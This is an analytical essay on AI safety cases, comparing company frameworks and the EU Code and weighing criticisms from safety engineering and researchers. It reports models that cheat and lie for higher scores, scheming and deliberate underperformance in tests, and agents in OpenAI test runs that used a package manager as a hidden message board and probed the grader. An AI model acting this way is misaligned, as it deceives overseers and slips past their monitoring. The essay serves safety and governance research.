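Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for companies to game. He asks who would audit the reports and judge whether they were good enough, and sees outside evaluators working inside the companies as a possible partial answer.

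## How the cases compare, and what critics say

Different companies will give quite different documents to whoever judges these arguments. The two tables below compare the companies' arrangements with the European Code. The first covers what a developer has to argue and when.

| Arrangement | What triggers the argument | Top claim | Acceptance criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | A critical threshold for misuse or machine learning research, before external deployment; high-risk internal use past a machine learning threshold | The safeguards keep the added likelihood of harm low enough | An "acceptable level", without a number |
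| Anthropic, Safeguards Report (2025) | Staff can't rule out that the model has passed a threshold | The safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse | Seven criteria, which Anthropic took to mean "significant obstacles" |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports (since 2026) | Three to six months have passed, or a new model adds significantly to the risk | The benefits justify the remaining risk | None fixed in advance |
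| OpenAI, Safeguards Reports (since 2025) | A High or Critical capability threshold | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A pass mark for each safeguard, but none for the whole set |
| OpenAI, training plan (2026) | Any frontier RL run | The run is safe enough to go ahead | None published |
| EU Code | A model with systemic risk goes on the market | The risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Risk tiers or another criterion, which the company chooses |

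The second covers what happens to the argument once someone has written it.

| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who can reject it | What the public sees | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | Staff | An unnamed "governance function" | No promise to publish | No external deployment, but development can continue |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Report (2025) | Staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A redacted report | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
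| Anthropic, Risk Reports (since 2026) | Staff | The same two people, and sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A redacted report | No automatic delay, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, Safeguards Reports (since 2025) | Staff | The chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | A summary in the system card | More tests, stronger safeguards or a narrower release |
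| OpenAI, training plan (2026) | The training team, with a dissent report by someone else | Any of three senior employees | No completed case by late November 2026, as far as is known | The run doesn't go ahead |
| EU Code | The company | The company before release, the Commission afterwards | A summary, where necessary | More safeguards or restrictions; the Commission can order a withdrawal |

No arrangement sets a number for acceptable risk. Some set measurable standards, but only for the model's abilities or for a single safeguard. A company can therefore pass every measurable test in its policy and still have to decide, with no stated standard, whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

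The newer arrangements rely less on capability thresholds, which proved too ambiguous for Anthropic to apply with confidence. A date or the start of a training run is much harder to dispute than whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a company that has to write safety arguments more often will reuse more of its old text, as OpenAI did when its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described the protection of ChatGPT agent's weights.

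Anthropic's 2025 procedure combined a detailed public argument with a promise not to deploy the model if the argument failed. No later company arrangement has both. Anthropic still publishes long reports but has dropped most of the promise. OpenAI's three approvers can stop a training run, but the public may never see their reasons. Under the Code, an outsider with real power reads the whole argument, though possibly after the model is on sale.

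### Departures from safety engineering

Safety engineers have a more basic complaint. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York point out that researchers recommend safety cases for AI because the method has a long record in dangerous industries. That record supports the recommendation only if AI safety cases keep the techniques those industries use, and the York researchers think several are missing.

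The largest difference is timing. In the AI literature, a developer typically finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, for instance by checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but passengers are safe mainly because of engineering decisions made before testing. For an AI developer, such decisions might include leaving some biology out of the training data, or rejecting a more capable design because its reasoning would be harder for people to read. Feakins and colleagues want the safety argument to cover these decisions and to stay in use until the developer retires the system.

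They find other departures too:

- **Separate cases for separate stages.** Hilton and colleagues, in a paper on open problems, discuss a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect the others, so nobody would be assessing the whole system.
- **Missing arguments.** In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Established notation requires an argument in between, to explain why the evidence supports the claim.
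- **Fixed rules.** Clymer and colleagues suggest turning good safety arguments into hard standards. Safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each operator argue how it has met them.
- **A high bar for harm.** Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it can do that much damage.
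- **Little about the organisation.** Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a developer's culture matter for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think they matter more as systems become more capable.

The missing arguments matter most for a reviewer. If a developer attaches a test score directly to a broad claim without stating the assumption that the test resembles real use, nobody is likely to challenge that assumption. The threshold for what counts as harm matters because small failures are often the only evidence about large ones, and a company that records only catastrophes will have nothing on record until one happens.

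Feakins and colleagues would instead start with the hazards. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the events that could cause harm, and keeps a *hazard log* that assigns someone to deal with each one. It removes a hazard if it can, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. A named *risk owner* then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work. The developer assembles the safety argument only after these steps, with separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Feakins and colleagues also want industry standards for each hazard, like the integrity levels that carmakers follow, though they note that engineers have long had reservations about such levels.

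In their short example for weapons, dangerous knowledge enters a model through its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also uses *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may also have to accept that training on human feedback makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

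This is better than an unexplained list of safeguards, because each safeguard addresses a weakness in the one before it. But the example doesn't include an estimate of how often the model would still help an attacker, so the risk owner wouldn't know how much risk she was accepting. The companies' own reports also lack this estimate.

Feakins and colleagues recommend a rule from British regulation for this decision. An operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. As an invented example, suppose a new safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the operator values the damage at $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth about $50 million. The operator would have to buy it for $60 million, because that isn't grossly more, but could probably decline if it cost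 $5 billion.

If the disaster is human extinction, though, the answer depends entirely on the value the company assigns to it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity could appear infinite and say the rule eases this problem. The rule can only do so if someone first chooses a finite value, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. It would still make companies explain why they had rejected a safeguard, which none of the arrangements in the tables clearly requires.

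Defenders of the AI approach could reply that the older industries are a poor model. Engineers in those industries mostly manage very complicated machines built from parts they understand. AI developers don't design what a model learns, and the model may work against their tests. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with AI systems.

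Feakins and colleagues' criticism of timing applies better to the proposals of 2024 than to practice in 2026. OpenAI now plans to write its cases before training. In its February argument about sabotage, Anthropic cited the absence of training tasks that might reward seeking power, which is the kind of evidence from development that these critics want. Their other criticisms still apply. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for instance, found that the company had defined neither the system nor the harm clearly enough.

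### Whether companies can write them in time

Greenblatt objects that companies will run out of time. In 2025, he gave companies a less than 20% chance of successfully making a *high-assurance* safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, assuming they build such AI within four years. The case would have to show, in a form that others can audit, that the total chance of the company causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25%.

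He sees two main obstacles. The company would have to protect its weights against the most determined operations of the most capable states, and it would have to rule out scheming. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence would be good enough for him to put the probability of scheming at about 3%. The company would then still need to reduce the risk by a factor of 12, to 0.25%, and he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction through monitoring and restrictions would be infeasible. If these judgements are independent, there is about a 9% chance that the evidence is that good and the tenfold reduction is feasible. Even then, the remaining risk would be 0.3%, which is slightly too high before adding the risk that the weights are stolen.

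Nobody can score the forecast until the four years are over, but events in 2026 mostly point in the direction Greenblatt expected. OpenAI treats a real safety case as an aspiration. Many people had expected Anthropic to pause if it couldn't show that risk was acceptable, but it withdrew most of that promise, citing the difficulty of security against states as one reason.

The technical evidence is also discouraging. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's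 board and its Safety and Security Committee, though he was speaking for himself. A company would struggle to convince an auditor that the risk is below 0.25% while a member of its oversight committee holds this view.

The 2026 pauses count somewhat against Greenblatt's view that companies won't slow down. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and cancelled a release, which set it back somewhat. But it did so after specific incidents and bad test results, and resumed within weeks. Greenblatt thought clear evidence of danger might change what companies do. He doubted that a company would stop for years merely because it couldn't prove its model was safe, and no company has done that.

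Greenblatt also suggests that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that writing safety cases may be bad for their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is really objecting to the AI version. They may be right, but they don't address the deadline, because a case that covers every stage of development takes more work than one written at the end.

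A narrower case is much more achievable. Anthropic wrote its argument about biological misuse, which covered only novices and one kind of weapon, in time for the launch of Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt also accepts that a case for a 5% risk would be more feasible than one for 0.25%. But he thinks that if a company would go ahead anyway, it should treat the exercise as an analysis of risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports are close to that alternative, both in name and in what happens when the findings are unfavorable.

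### How doubts combine

A company that finishes its safety case still has to decide how far to trust it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) showed with their seven-part cyber case that small doubts about each step can leave a large doubt about the whole.

In a case with ten steps, 95% confidence in each gives about 60% confidence in the whole if the steps are independent. The figure could be as high as 95% if the steps tend to fail together, or as low as 50% if they tend to fail separately.

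A broken argument doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, since a company can be right for the wrong reasons. The overall risk is

P(disaster) = P(argument holds) × P(disaster | argument holds) + P(argument fails) × P(disaster | argument fails)

With the 60% figure, the argument has a 40% chance of failing. If there is no risk when the argument holds, and the company accepts a 0.1% chance of disaster, then the chance of disaster when the argument fails can be at most 0.25%, because 40% of 0.25% is 0.1%. The company would have to be almost certain that its model is harmless even if its reasoning is wrong, and if it already knew that, it would hardly need the safety case.

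A company can strengthen its safety case by adding a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments are each 60% likely to hold, there is an 84% chance that at least one does. The improvement is smaller if they share a weakness. For example, an inability argument and a control argument may both assume that the model didn't deliberately underperform in tests. If there is a 20% chance that it did, which would break both arguments, and each is still 60% likely to hold overall, the chance that at least one holds falls to 75%.

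Even rough percentages can show where to spend effort. Suppose nine steps are at 99% and one is at 60%, which multiply to a total of about 55%. Raising the weak step to 90% lifts the total to 82%, while raising the other nine to 99.9% lifts it only to 59%. A company might still prefer to improve the strong steps, because running another thousand automated test prompts is easier than finding out whether it would notice a secret jailbreak.

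### Arguments written after the decision

The percentages are useful only if the people choosing them are willing to be pessimistic, and a team writing a safety case for a product its company already intends to sell has a strong reason not to be.

The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for about 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that with proper care they would have identified the fire hazard and could have prevented the loss.

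The Nimrod team could point to three decades of flights. An AI company usually has only a few months of experience with the previous model, which may behave differently from the next one. But a company that has released many models without disaster faces a similar temptation to treat its safety case as a formality. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", meaning a case that only confirms what its writers already believed.

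*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same concern about researchers. Those whose task is to argue that a model is safe have an incentive to reason towards that conclusion. Joshua Clymer, who has written several of the main papers on AI safety cases, replies that building these arguments has improved his understanding of the risks. It made him think, for example, about faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to matter in use. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000. A developer that tests 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous behavior. If the product handles a million conversations a day, the model will behave dangerously in about 100 of them.

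Clymer and his critics can both be right. Writing the argument can help a researcher who is free to conclude that the model is unsafe, but it helps much less when the launch date is already fixed.

David Robinson's account of OpenAI gives some idea of those working conditions. Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, published on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his complaint that sprinting from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

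Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every 15 weeks on average, much less than the six months Anthropic's trial misalignment case took.

Robinson also wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI was therefore using a method from those industries without hiring the people who practise it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices that worked for 2025's models can no longer prevent serious incidents. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International.

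These complaints about speed, expertise and culture describe conditions that would encourage confirmation bias, but they don't establish that anyone wrote a particular report to defend a decision already made. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary, because bad results changed the company's plans.

Mowshowitz also reports an exchange between Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to spread "iterative deployment", and an OpenAI employee who thinks it was a great success. Brundage accepts that companies can learn some things only from real use, but he objects when they release products with flaws they already know about, because this gets the product out sooner and teaches them nothing. A safety case could help to distinguish releases that teach the developer something from those that don't, if the developer had to list the known flaws and explain what it expected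 to learn by releasing the model before fixing them.

A company can counter the bias by fixing the acceptance criterion before it sees the results, as the worked proposals recommend, or by paying someone to argue the other side. Among the arrangements in the tables, only OpenAI's training plan includes a named role for a dissenter.

Clymer and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2024, a risk case to accompany the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave had recommended "risk case" as a replacement name for "safety case", to remind writers to manage risk and not assume safety. Its rejection is therefore little evidence about the value of a second document by a different writer. The better test would be whether dissenters' objections ever stop or change a training run, and OpenAI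 hasn't published anything that would let outsiders check.

### A system without a clear edge

The criticisms so far suggest that AI companies should borrow more from safety engineering, but Long doubts that they can. In his November 2026 post, he argues that anyone who tries to apply the method to an advanced AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study these same problems in *agent foundations*, the theory of what an agent is and how it pursues goals.

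One difficulty is where to draw the *system boundary*, which separates the system being assessed from its surroundings. If designers draw it too tightly, they leave out things they are responsible for, and no one deals with the resulting risks. Drawing it too widely makes them answer for things they can't control. For a car, the boundary is fairly obvious, with the brakes inside it and the weather outside.

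The July breach of Hugging Face shows how much harder this is for AI agents. OpenAI meant its test runs to be independent. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (2026), an essay on the incident, product manager Petri Autio describes how the agents used an internal package manager, a tool for distributing software, as a message board to share what they had learned. Most of the tasks discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had solved before. Some agents also found the test's public code and developed a mistaken theory of how the grader worked.

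Autio asks what "the agent" was in this episode. It could have been the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that communicated through the message board. If the agent is a single copy, better training might be enough, but if it is the group, the company also has to find and close the channels between copies. A safety case that covered only one copy could have been correct about that copy and still have failed to cover the attack.

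Clymer and colleagues have a partial answer. They divide a deployment into subsystems, such as a model together with the classifier that monitors it. The developer first argues that no subsystem could cause a catastrophe alone, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. This at least requires the developer to consider groups of agents, but the number of interactions grows quickly. A hundred runs form 4,950 pairs, and many more larger groups. The developer also has to recognise each channel through which agents could interact, and a package manager is hard to recognise as one before an agent uses it that way.

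Safety engineers also specify the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. A carmaker might claim that its automated driving is safe on dry motorways in daylight, and design the car to return control to the driver when it rains. A general-purpose assistant has no such natural limits. People use it for tax returns, medical questions and computer code, and an agent with internet access can move from one setting to another during a single task. The developer can list the uses it has tested, but much of the product's value comes from uses nobody anticipated.

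A company can make a safety case easier to write by restricting the system. When OpenAI cut its training runs off from the live internet, it created a boundary that engineers can inspect and attack. Releasing a model only to vetted laboratories similarly limits the conditions it operates in. Both restrictions reduce the generality that makes the model worth building, so a company under commercial pressure will want to relax them as soon as it can.

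Robinson's two requests reflect the same division. He wants companies to hire people who know how to run dangerous facilities, and he wants new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching. On The Ezra Klein Show, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. An engineer from a nuclear plant could improve the parts of a case that deal with access, alarms, staff and emergency shutdown, but she would have no established method for supporting the claim that a model will behave safely in a situation it has never encountered.
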